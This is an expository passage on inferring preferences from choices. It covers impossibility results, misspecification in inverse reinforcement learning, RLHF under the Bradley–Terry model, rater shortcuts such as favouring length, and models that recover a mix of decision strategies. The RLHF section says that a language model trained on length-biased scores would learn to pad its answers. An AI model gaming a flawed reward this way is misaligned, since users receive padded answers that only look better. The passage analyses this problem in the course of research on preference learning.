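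Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational and a simple model of random error is roughly right. He doubts that this extends to designing a city or running a company. He also guesses that a better understanding of the mind would show that the question has no well-defined answer. The table does provide some evidence, however, because it includes what the person would say if asked whether taking B was a mistake, though it is hard to decide how much to trust that answer.

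Real observers don't have the table either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that behaviour in one environment may not determine behaviour in another, even for an AI system that maximises a known utility and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the first environment. In the paper's example, a medical AI learns how well two treatments work. Two models of the disease fit everything it has learned but favour opposite treatments for patients who also take a blood pressure drug.

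### Assumptions about mistakes

Inferring what people want may still be possible despite these results. People constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which wants are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few such assumptions and enough data will be sufficient to infer what someone wants.

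The assumptions have to come from outside the choices. An earlier post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, illustrates this with a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses another. The switch could be keeping the machine from doing what it wants, freeing it from a constraint, or changing what it wants. Likewise, a letting agent's phone call might make the person choose badly, stop them from overthinking, or make a low rent more attractive to them. An observer who assumes that wants stay the same and that people choose better with more time will treat B as a mistake. Those assumptions are sensible, but the two choices would be the same even if they were false.

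Economists can't avoid such assumptions by treating people as fully rational. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) point out that someone who chooses candy over an apple might be happier if offered only the apple, because there would be no temptation to resist. The person's choices from each set of options do not show which set makes them better off.

With a suitable assumption, however, choices can reveal both a mistake and a preference. In an example from Kőszegi and Rabin, a person about to watch a series of coin flips prefers a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails to one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. After the coin lands heads three times, they prefer the second bet. If the coin doesn't affect how much the person values money, they must believe that tails is due. Someone who maximises expected winnings would have to think the chance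 of heads was lower than 46%. After three heads, the same person also prefers four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Since they expect tails, they are mainly choosing between four oranges and five apples, so they like oranges more. An observer could instead claim that the person enjoys betting on tails after heads, and no choice would refute it. Kőszegi and Rabin reject that explanation because the observer has to invent it afterwards for each new case, whereas a mistaken belief lets the observer predict new cases.

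### Limits on switching

Psychology can also narrow the possibilities, because people don't switch strategies arbitrarily. Suppose the selection rule can depend only on whether there is a deadline, and the person chose both B and D without one. They must then have used the same strategy both times, but none of the three listed strategies picks both B and D under any set of weights. The observer would know that the list or the rule was wrong, which they could never learn if the selection rule were unrestricted. Under some conditions, limits like this on the selection rule make it possible to recover the utility function.

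But the evidence for such limits comes largely from laboratory studies, and applying them to someone choosing a flat assumes that the person switches strategies in the same way as the people studied. The limits rule out the reversed person only if the observer excludes strategies that seek the worst option. Almost anyone would exclude them, because wanting something normally involves trying to get it, but that reason comes from the meaning of wanting, not from the observed choices.

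### Evidence other than choices

The theorems concern what people do, so evidence about how they decide can help separate utility from strategy where choices cannot. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. If she wants to win his money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls because it is high. If she wants to flatter him by losing, she estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls because it is low. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation. She calls either way, but anyone who could inspect her reasoning could tell which one she had, provided they could recognise which part of the reasoning represented her chance of winning.

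Observers can also ask people about their mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) had participants state which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them make choices between lotteries that could violate those rules. When a choice conflicted with a rule, many participants revised the choice to follow the rule. This supports treating the original choices as errors by the participants' own standards.

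People's standards for what counts as a rational choice can also change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a choice problem. Some participants changed their minds after the researchers argued for one of the answers, so a person could defend a choice and later call it a mistake.

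## How errors about strategy affect rewards learned by AI systems

An AI system that learns a reward function from people's choices has to assume some model of how they choose, and that model will always be partly wrong. Researchers have found cases where a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward function, and others where it leads to a badly wrong one. Developers can tolerate small errors in the reward function and improve the model over time, but large errors are a much harder problem.

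### A task left until the last day

The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which the observer is wrong about only one feature of how a person decides. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and each day she either works or relaxes. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1 unit and later brings a reward R, minus a tiny penalty for each day she delays. The observer knows the size of the loss and the penalty but must infer R. Alice relaxes for eight days and does the work on the ninth.

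Steinhardt and Evans compared two models of Alice. In the "Optimal" model, she picks the best action with an unknown amount of random error. Without errors, she would do the work on the first day if R were worth it, and otherwise never do it.

The "Possibly Discounting" model adds the possibility that Alice discounts hyperbolically, weighting an outcome t days away by 1/(1 + kt). Suppose k is 1, and the work has a utility of −1 and brings a reward with a utility of 5 three days later. Working today is then worth −1 + 5/4 = 0.25 to Alice, while working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 5/5 = 0.5. She therefore puts the work off until the last day, when the only alternative is never doing it.

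After watching Alice relax for six days, an observer using the Optimal model is very confident that R is too small to make the work worthwhile, meaning that she doesn't care about the task. When she finishes it on the ninth day, the observer's estimate jumps back to roughly where it was before the first day. The model can explain eight days of waiting followed by work only as a large amount of random error, much as the logit model could explain the two conflicting choices of flats only by setting β to 0. An observer using the Possibly Discounting model never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care.

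Checking predictions may not reveal such a mistake. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly, while an observer who understands the goal but has a few details wrong may do worse. Testing more detailed predictions, such as how the person studies, might favour the correct explanation. Steinhardt and Evans call this objection reasonable but note that language models based on simple word sequences long predicted text better than models that included grammar.

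### Which errors a model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determined in general which errors about a person's decision strategy an observer can tolerate. Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem, their results concern an observer who has chosen a specific model of the person.

Let g be the way the person actually turns a reward function into behaviour, and let f be the observer's model of g. If the true reward function is R\*, the observer sees the behaviour g(R\*) and looks for a reward function R′ such that f(R′) = g(R\*). The model f is robust to misspecification with g if three conditions hold: every such R′ is equivalent to R\*, whatever R\* is; the observer would also infer a reward function equivalent to the true one if f were correct; and f can produce every behaviour that g produces.

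Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether the reward functions R′ and R\* are equivalent. The weaker standard requires them to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

| Observer's model | Errors that keep the optimal policies right | Errors that keep the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None |
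| Boltzmann | Any, as long as the best action is always the most likely | Only a wrong value of β |

Suppose three flats have utilities of 3, 2 and 0, and a person picks the best one 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1 infers a utility gap of ln 8, or about 2.1, between the best flat and each of the others, and no gap between the other two. The observer has identified the best flat, but if someone else rents it, the observer will think the person would be equally happy with either of the other two.

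The hurried flat hunter, who always takes flat B when the agent is on the phone, doesn't meet even the weaker condition. The Boltzmann model can account for occasional mistakes, but not for a person who consistently chooses the worse option in some situations.

When a person makes a sequence of decisions, the observer also needs the right discount factor ρ, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that however small the error in ρ, the observer cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions. The distance is 0 when both functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 when one ranking reverses the other. They had presumed in 2023 that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct result. The observer also cannot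 guarantee a distance below 0.5 after an error, however small, about how actions affect what happens next.

This sensitivity comes from an ambiguity described earlier. Adding Φ(s) − ρ·E[Φ(s′)] to the reward doesn't change the behaviour of someone who discounts by ρ, because the added terms cancel over time. If the observer assumes 0.95 and the person's true factor is 0.94, the terms no longer cancel completely, and 0.01 times Φ is left over. This remainder can be arbitrarily large because Φ can be. However, a smaller error in ρ requires a larger Φ to leave the same remainder, and few people's real preferences may contain such large terms that almost cancel. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some reward functions could avoid the problem, provided the observer doesn't rule out the true one.

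Skalse and Abate also proved that no continuous model, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a small error when behaviour differs slightly from what the model implies. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, someone who prefers flat A by 0.02 picks it 50.5% of the time, and someone who prefers flat B by 0.02 picks A 49.5% of the time. A shift of one percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference. This is the largest possible error on their scale, which doesn't measure how strong the preference is, but someone this close to indifference loses little by getting the wrong flat.

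Skalse's thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, brings these results together and recommends using inverse reinforcement learning cautiously and checking the reward functions it produces. It adds that even a correct model can leave too much ambiguity for the learned reward function to work reliably in a new environment. The analysis assumes unlimited data and includes no tests on human behaviour. Skalse suggests extending it to more realistic models, including hyperbolic discounting like Alice's.

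### When the error stays bounded

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They measure how wrong the observer's model is by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's behaviour. In a single situation this is

D = Σₐ p(a)·ln(p(a)/q(a))

where p(a) is the actual probability of action a and q(a) is the probability the observer assumes. The worst-case divergence is the largest value of D over all situations and all possible reward functions. The weighted divergence is the average of D over the situations the person actually meets, given the person's true reward function.

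Even a tiny worst-case divergence between the model and the person's behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. If actions vary continuously, then for any set of observations there is a possible person who fits the model almost perfectly, yet whose inferred reward parameters have a squared error more than half of the largest possible. Hong and colleagues construct such a person by changing the behaviour only at the exact actions the observer recorded. In their example, one action and its immediate neighbours become a billion times more likely, but only for certain reward functions. Real people have no reason to deviate from the model at exactly the actions an observer happens to record.

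Under an extra condition, the error stays in proportion to the weighted divergence:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × weighted divergence

The condition requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be strongly concave in the reward parameters, both for the real person and for the model. The constant c measures how strongly it curves. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as a parameter rises, raising the parameter further must not make it more likely again.

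Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in grid mazes and in a game about landing a spacecraft. The simulated players underestimated chance, cared too much about immediate rewards or were still learning to play. In each case, a smaller divergence went with a smaller error in the inferred reward. The researchers also recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a program to imitate them. As they moved the observer's model step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation, the inferred reward became steadily more accurate. The results are encouraging, but the tests were simple because the observer had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad.

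Skalse and Abate object to measuring error by the distance between reward parameters. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance even though the person's preferences stay the same. Two reward functions with very small values can also be close together even if they imply opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate further object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and don't establish when the concavity condition should hold. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a simple navigation problem can violate the condition.

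Strategy switching can violate it too. Suppose a list of flats includes a very expensive one, so the more someone cares about rent, the more they can lose by choosing badly. Someone who cares slightly more about rent than size compares only rents and takes the cheapest flat. Someone who cares a little more about rent than that compares the flats on every feature, and takes one that costs slightly more but is much larger. Someone who cares far more about rent than size also compares every feature, but takes the cheapest flat. As the weight on rent rises, the chance of taking the cheapest flat therefore falls and then rises again.

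### The size of a strategy switch

A strategy switch is a large deviation by Hong and colleagues' measure, D, in the situation where it happens. Suppose a person chooses between flats A and B many times. When calm, the person follows the logit model exactly with β = 1 and picks B 23% of the time. When hurried, the person always picks B. D for the hurried choices is ln(1/0.23), or about 1.46. If the person were never hurried but had a β of 2 instead of 1, D would be only 0.08.

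The weighted divergence depends on how often the person is in a hurry and on whether the observer treats hurry and calm as different situations.

| Share of hurried choices | Weighted divergence, deadline recorded | Weighted divergence, deadline not recorded | Inferred advantage of A (true value 1.2), deadline not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.34 | −0.5 |

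On average, a person's choices therefore deviate only slightly from the model if the person rarely switches strategies, and much more if the person switches regularly. Leaving out the deadline makes the model look more accurate, because averaging hurried choices with unhurried ones partly hides the errors in the hurried ones. But the observer still underestimates A's advantage when a tenth of the choices are hurried, and wrongly concludes that B is better when half are.

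### Learning from pairwise comparisons

Developers often train language models on people's comparisons of two answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. They usually assume that people choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, which is the logit model for two options with β = 1 and scores in place of utilities.

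Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied hidden context, which is anything that influences raters' comparisons of answers but is missing from the reward model's data. It can be the rater's identity, the rater's instructions or some source of irrationality. A rater's decision strategy also fits the definition. They proved that if raters compare all pairs equally often, the learned scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average win rate against the others.

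When the Bradley–Terry model fits the data best, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the answer with more actual wins must have the higher score.

Suppose answer X is short and accurate, Y is accurate but padded, and Z is fairly long and contains an error. A rater who reads carefully ranks them X, Y, Z. A rater who prefers longer answers ranks them Y, Z, X. The results below assume that raters read carefully in 60% of comparisons and choose the longer answer in the other 40%. Only differences between scores matter, so X's score is set to 0.

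| Answer | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Average win rate | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

X beats each of the other answers in a majority of comparisons and is the best answer on careful reading, but Y gets the highest score because it always beats Z. The fitted model implies that raters prefer Y to X 58% of the time, but they actually do so 40% of the time. A language model trained on these scores would learn to pad its answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this kind of misranking as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to rank first an option that beats every other one head to head.

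If raters read carefully in a share q of comparisons, the average win rate is q for X and 1 − q/2 for Y, so X comes first only if q is above two thirds. If raters use the shortcut in just over a third of comparisons, the padded answer, Y, comes first. This result also depends on Z, because at that rate X would get the higher score if raters compared only X and Y.

Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann model finds the best option whenever that option is always the most likely choice, but their conditions exclude behaviour that is impossible under the observer's model, as the raters' behaviour is here. Their result allows the reward for an action to depend on the situation, so X could have one reward when compared with Y and another when compared with Z. A reward model gives X the same score in both comparisons, and no single set of scores can produce win rates of 60%, 60% and 100%.

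Preference learning ranks answers by their average utility if the errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, with exceptions for some unusual distributions. A person who uses length as a shortcut for judging quality breaks this condition, because the errors always favor long answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that when hidden context affects the comparisons, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

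However, an observer can sometimes detect hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer, and trained them on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. From a drop like this, an observer can infer that hidden context affected the ratings, but not whether the raters differed in their instructions, tastes or strategies.

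### Shortcuts that raters use

Recent studies provide good evidence that raters are inconsistent, but weaker evidence that shortcuts are the cause. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters compared pairs of answers, repeated the comparisons three days later, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, this is the rate expected if raters pick their usual favourite 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The other 20% of choices could come from a shortcut or from random error.

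*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two datasets in which people rated prompts or answers on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. When the same person rated two harmful prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases, although this figure comes from only three pairs of prompts.

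The less consistent half of the raters also judged prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, so the inconsistency didn't simply average out. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't fully explain these results, because inconsistencies remained among raters who passed attention checks. They suggest that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant. That would fit a change of strategy, but the ratings don't show how raters made their judgments.

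Length is the best-documented shortcut that raters may be using to judge answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects earlier findings that raters favour longer answers and answers that match their own beliefs, and that training greatly amplifies even a slight preference for length. But length can also be a sign of quality. Good legal answers, for example, are often long because they cover exceptions and details. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which studies evaluations of legal work, about 66% of the above-chance advantage of preference judgments was associated with length. *Reward Bias Substitution* also reports that some earlier attempts to remove the effect of length more than doubled reward models' failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer.

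Other studies recorded how people read. According to *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), people comparing two answers side by side paid more attention to the beginning of an answer than to the rest, and read the left answer faster than the right. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people and found different reading patterns for preferred and rejected answers. A shortcut would produce uneven reading, but a careful reader may also skim an answer after finding a serious mistake in it.

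People who check an AI system's work may rely on the system instead of judging for themselves. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected labels suggested by an AI system, and those with a more favourable view of AI left more errors uncorrected. Offering performance-based payments to the best performers made no meaningful difference. The uncorrected errors were real mistakes because the task had right answers. However, correcting labels differs from choosing between two answers.

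Collecting more ratings would not remove a shortcut that many raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) shows with a mathematical model that a systematic shift in some judgments can survive averaging, but testing where such a shift comes from would take data on individual raters or controlled experiments. Horter and colleagues reduce the influence of comparisons that look biased. They simulated the biased judgments, by default making the biased answer win three times out of four, so their results don't show how often real raters are biased. The studies of real raters don't establish how often people judge by length alone, so it is unclear whether they do so in more than a third of comparisons, the share above which the padded answer would come first.

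## When the mix of strategies can be recovered from choices

Choices alone can sometimes show how often people use each of several strategies, even if no single choice reveals which strategy produced it. The impossibility results described earlier don't rule this out, because they allow a person's strategy to be anything. Two papers start from a fixed list of strategies instead. *A Random Rule Model* (Seror, 2026) combines many menus of two options each, while *Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) requires only one menu, but with more options.

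### Rules that disagree

In Seror's model, people choose between a left and a right option by applying one rule from a list the observer knows. A rule recommends left, recommends right or, if the options tie, abstains. The rules have no personal settings, such as attribute weights, so the observer can work out every recommendation before seeing any choices. What the observer doesn't know is how often people use each rule. These frequencies, the rule weights, depend only on the menu's features, so that

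share choosing left = (weight of the rules recommending left) / (weight of the rules recommending either side)

Suppose the options are gambles and the list has three rules. Rule f picks the gamble whose worst payoff is better, g the one whose best payoff is better, and h the one whose most likely payoff is better. Two menus with the same features are enough to find the weights.

| Menu | Left | Right | Share choosing left | Conclusion |
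|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f | g, h | 50% | f has weight 0.5 |
| 2 | f, g | h | 80% | f and g together have 0.8, so g has 0.3 and h has 0.2 |

The menus must share their features because f might otherwise have a different weight in each. The rules' recommendations must also differ in enough ways. If g and h recommended the same side in every menu with these features, the observer would learn only their combined weight, 0.5. Seror proves that finding the weights of n rules requires n − 1 menus, none of whose equations follows from the others.

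Any further menu tests whether the list of strategies is correct. Suppose that in a third menu, people using f or h choose left and people using g choose right. If the list is correct, 70% should choose left. If the 20% of choices attributed to h actually come from people who always take the right-hand gamble, the proportions in the first two menus would be the same, but only 50% would choose left in the third.

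The observer infers a selection rule by comparing the weights across menus with different features. Seror assumes that the weight of rule s is proportional to exp(αₛ + βₛ·z), where z stands for the features. With a single feature, such as a complexity score, each one-point increase multiplies the ratio of any two weights by a constant for that pair. Suppose rules f, g and h have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at a score of 0, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 at a score of 1. The ratio of f's weight to h's falls from 2.5 to 0.4, and the ratio of g's to h's falls from 1.5 to 0.6. At a score of 2, these ratios should be 0.064 and 0.24, which gives weights of about 0.05, 0.18 and 0.77. With d features, the observer needs weights at d + 1 combinations of features that vary independently.

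### Thousands of gambles

Seror applied the model to choices13k, a dataset that Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. People recruited online chose one gamble from each pair and received a payment based on one randomly selected choice. Peterson and colleagues analysed 9,831 pairs, while the largest earlier dataset had fewer than 300.

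They used the data to train neural networks under looser and looser assumptions. The strictest network, "neural EU", could learn any utility function for money but had to multiply utilities by probabilities and add the results. "Neural PT" could also distort the probabilities, as in prospect theory, and "neural CPT" did so in the way cumulative prospect theory prescribes. A "value-based" network could value each gamble in any way that ignored the other gamble, and a "context-dependent" network could take the other gamble into account. The largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other.

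Peterson and colleagues then built a simpler model, the "mixture of theories", based on the hypothesis that people use different strategies for different problems. It blends two utility functions, one of which shows loss aversion, and two ways of weighting probabilities, one of which exaggerates small probabilities. Two networks take both gambles as input and set the blend. They act as a kind of selection rule, although they select among utility functions and probability weightings rather than step-by-step procedures. The model predicted the majority's choice in 84% of pairs, about as often as the context-dependent network (85%) and more often than neural EU (81%).

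Seror's list has twelve rules. The table shows what each recommends for a pair of gambles from an earlier example, with A on the left. A pays 80 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 10, and B pays 45 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 30. The last two columns give each rule's average share of the choices under two ways of fitting the model.

| Rule: pick the gamble with… | Pick | Share, fitted for prediction | Share, two-step method |
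|---|---|---|---|
| Better worst payoff | B | 5% | 13% |
| Better best payoff | A | 5% | 17% |
| Better midpoint of worst and best | A | 1% | 0% |
| Better most likely payoff | A | 6% | 2% |
| Advantage in the most striking contrast | B | 9% | 23% |
| Advantage in the second most striking contrast | B | 4% | 7% |
| Smaller regrets throughout | A | 7% | 10% |
| Smaller median regret | A | 3% | 4% |
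| Smaller possible disappointment | B | 2% | 0% |
| Smaller second-largest disappointment | B | 3% | 0% |
| Left-hand position | A | 28% | 11% |
| Right-hand position | B | 26% | 12% |

A contrast compares an extreme payoff of one gamble with an extreme payoff of the other, and its size is the difference between them divided by one more than their sum. The largest contrast here is between A's 10 and B's 45 (35/56, or 0.63), so the rule picks B. Regret is what a person misses by not taking the other gamble, and disappointment is how far a payoff falls short of the gamble's most likely one. Six of the twelve rules pick A and six pick B, and the method needs this kind of disagreement.

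The two-step method follows the identification argument directly. Seror described each menu by twelve features, such as the gaps in expected value and in worst payoff. Almost no two menus had identical features, so Seror sorted them into 50 groups of similar menus. The rules disagreed in enough ways in 41 groups, more than the 12 the method needs. But the proof requires identical features, so the method works here only if the weights change smoothly between similar menus. The other fitting method doesn't use groups and searches for the selection rule that best predicts the share choosing left.

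The next table gives the mean squared error of the predictions. For choices13k, Seror fitted each model to 90% of the menus, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 50 random splits. The last column gives the error on a second dataset for models trained on choices13k.

| Model | choices13k | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of theories | 0.0114 | 0.0943 |
| Random Rule Model | 0.0117 | 0.0148 |
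| Context-dependent network | 0.0134 | 0.0173 |
| Value-based network | 0.0192 | 0.0323 |
| Neural PT | 0.0206 | 0.0325 |
| Neural CPT | 0.0215 | 0.0319 |
| Neural EU | 0.0222 | 0.0318 |

An error of 0.0117 means predictions typically miss by about 11 percentage points, compared with 15 for neural EU. The Random Rule Model closes 97% of the gap between neural EU and the mixture of theories. It is also much less able than the mixture to fit noise. When Seror shuffled the observed shares among the menus, the Random Rule Model did no better than predicting the same share for every menu, while the mixture of theories had about four fifths less error than that constant prediction.

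Accurate predictions are weak evidence that people use these particular rules, because an ensemble of decision trees, which describes no strategy, had an error of only 0.0096. A statistical test also rejected Seror's exponential formula for nine of the eleven rules tested, so people probably select rules in a way that follows a different formula. The weights within each group of menus don't depend on the exponential formula.

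### People who seem to ignore the gambles

The two rules that each always pick the same side, which Seror calls attention rules, account for about 54% of choices in the model fitted for prediction but only 23% under the two-step method. Taken literally, the 54% figure means that people ignored the gambles in more than half of their choices. Seror accepts that some of the choices attributed to these rules may be ones that the other ten rules fail to explain.

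The formula for the weights shows how this could happen. If only the two attention rules were on the list, the probability of choosing left would be

P(left) = exp(α₁ + β₁·z) / (exp(α₁ + β₁·z) + exp(α₂ + β₂·z))

This is a logit model of the menu's features, one of which is the gap in expected value. Someone who maximises expected value with some noise would fit it perfectly, and the observer would conclude that this person never looks at the gambles. No other rule on the list uses expected values, so careful choosers may well end up in the attention share. A person who ignored the gambles could not favour the left one only when it was better, but the model allows this because the balance between the two rules can vary from menu to menu.

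Removing the attention rules raises the model's error to 0.0201 and eliminates about four fifths of its improvement over neural EU. The other ten rules matter too, since a logit model that used only summary statistics of the gambles had an error of 0.0236.

Some of the inattention is probably real. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) compared choices13k with laboratory data on pairs in which one gamble stochastically dominates the other, meaning it offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given payoff and a better chance for some. For most such pairs, 84% to 100% of laboratory participants chose the dominant gamble, compared with 62% to 97% of online participants. Thomas and colleagues could explain more than half of the difference between the datasets by treating 27.6% of the online participants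 as guessing and the rest as noisier versions of the laboratory participants. That percentage is much closer to Seror's lower figure, although their model separates guessing from other noise differently.

Rule weights also changed with what Seror calls tradeoff complexity, which is the total distance between the two gambles' cumulative probability curves minus the gap in expected value. For A and B, it is 33.5 − 29.5 = 4. It is zero when one gamble dominates the other, and it grows as each gains more advantages over the other.

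As gambles became more complex, the attention rules and the rule based on the most striking contrast gained weight. The weight of the rule that requires smaller regrets throughout fell from its highest level to almost nothing, and the weight of the rule based on the most likely payoff peaked at moderate complexity. When Seror removed the attention rules, the weights of the other rules still changed in the same directions. The rise of the attention rules suggests that people may stop reading complicated gambles, but they may instead switch to a strategy missing from the list.

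### The second dataset

For the transfer test, Seror used 180 pairs of gambles from *Calibration Data for Choice Prediction Competition 2018 (CPC18)*, a collection of 510,750 paid choices. These pairs cover 354,400 choices by 686 people. Without refitting, the Random Rule Model's error rose only from 0.0117 to 0.0148, while the error of the mixture of theories rose to 0.0943.

The second figure is so bad that comparing the rules with it reveals little about them. When Seror scored the models on individual choices, the mixture of theories had a mean squared error of 0.271, worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% every time. The context-dependent network, with an error of 0.0173, is a more useful comparison, and the Random Rule Model beats it only modestly. A network that Thomas and colleagues trained on laboratory choices had an error of only 0.0064 on a somewhat different selection of CPC18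 problems. The rule weights therefore carry over reasonably well from online participants to laboratory ones, but they leave much unexplained.

### Matching types to options

Kops and colleagues ask what an observer can learn from the shares choosing each option in a single menu. They divide the choosers into behavioural types, which can differ in strategy, attention or taste. The observer knows which options each type might choose and which it never would, as with vegans and meat. In their notation,

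p = Mπ

where p lists the share choosing each option, π lists the share of each type, and M contains the probability that each type chooses each option.

They prove that the type shares are generically identified if and only if each type can be matched to a different option that it might choose. "Generically" means that the only exceptions are exact coincidences among the probabilities in M. If no such matching exists, the type shares are not identified, whatever those probabilities are. The menu must therefore have at least as many options as types. Seror's menus had two options each, so he could separate twelve rules only by combining menus.

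In the paper's main example, one type can choose only option x, another can choose x or z, and a third can choose x, y or z. The only way to match each type with a different option is to give x to the first, z to the second and y to the third. Three flats produce the same pattern when the observer doesn't know people's attribute weights. On rent, size and location, flat C from the earlier example scores 9, 4 and 4; flat D, also from that example, scores 4, 8 and 8; and a new flat, G, scores 8, 6 and 5.

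| Strategy | Flats it might pick | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | D | D |
| Lexicographic | C or D | C |
| Weighted adding | C, D or G | G |

Equal weighting always picks D, which has the highest unweighted total. The lexicographic strategy picks C if rent comes first and D if size or location does. Weighted adding can pick any of the three and is the only strategy that can pick G, so changing the share of people who use it would change how many choose G. With that share fixed, changing the share who use the lexicographic strategy would change how many choose C. Everyone else uses equal weighting, so no two sets of type shares can produce the same choices as long as M stays the same.

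If more than one matching exists, one type's choice probabilities can happen to equal a mix of other types' probabilities. Suppose people using equal weighting often add wrongly and choose D and G equally often, while people using the lexicographic strategy choose C and D equally often. If people using weighted adding choose D half the time and C and G a quarter of the time each, their choices look exactly like those of an even mix of the other two types. A small change in these probabilities would usually remove the coincidence, so Kops and colleagues treat such cases as exceptions. They also prove that there are no exceptions if no two separate groups of types have the same combined set of possible options.

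Even when there are no coincidences, the observer needs to know the probabilities in M to calculate the type shares. Suppose 60% of people choose D, 30% choose C and 10% choose G, and half of those using the lexicographic strategy put rent first. Both rows below reproduce these choice shares exactly.

| How people using weighted adding choose | Equal weighting | Lexicographic | Weighted adding |
|---|---|---|---|
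| D 25%, C 25%, G 50% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| D 25%, C 50%, G 25% | 40% | 20% | 40% |

The list of possible choices alone shows only that at least 10% of people used weighted adding. The missing probabilities depend on how much people care about rent, size and location, so the observer needs to know something about utility before measuring the mix of strategies.

The observer can also recover M by linking three choices made by each person. Kops and colleagues prove that this generically works if each menu allows enough matchings, and three menus like the one above would. But each person must remain the same type throughout, and the three choices must be independent once the type is known. "Lexicographic" is too broad a type to meet the independence condition, because someone who puts rent first will do so in all three menus. The observer would need separate types for people who put rent, size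 or location first.

Types can also be hard to separate if their choices depend on a hidden circumstance that affects everyone, such as the order in which a website lists the options. In another of the paper's examples, the observer doesn't know which circumstance applied to any choice, and four types choose as follows.

| Type | Circumstance a | Circumstance b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | w |
| 2 | y | w |
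| 3 | z | x |
| 4 | z | y |

Suppose circumstances a and b are equally common. If 10% of the population moves from type 3 to type 4, and another 10% from type 2 to type 1, then x is chosen more often and y less often under a, and the reverse happens under b, so the overall shares stay the same. Each type can still be matched to a different option, but that is no longer enough to recover the mix, because the circumstance links the types' probabilities.

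### Types as states of one person

Kops and colleagues note that the types can be different people or states that one person occupies at different times, so π could describe how often a flat hunter uses each strategy. In Seror's data, a weight of 0.5 on a rule could mean that half the participants always use it or that everyone uses it half the time, and Seror points out that the combined choices can't distinguish between the two.

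An observer can learn more if they know that all the choices come from one person with fixed attribute weights. Suppose someone chooses among C, D and G on many occasions, picks each flat at least once, never makes errors and uses only the three strategies in the table. Only weighted adding can produce G, and with fixed weights it produces G every time. The choices of C must then come from the lexicographic strategy with rent first, and the choices of D from equal weighting. The observer can therefore tell how often the person uses each strategy from how often they choose the corresponding flat.

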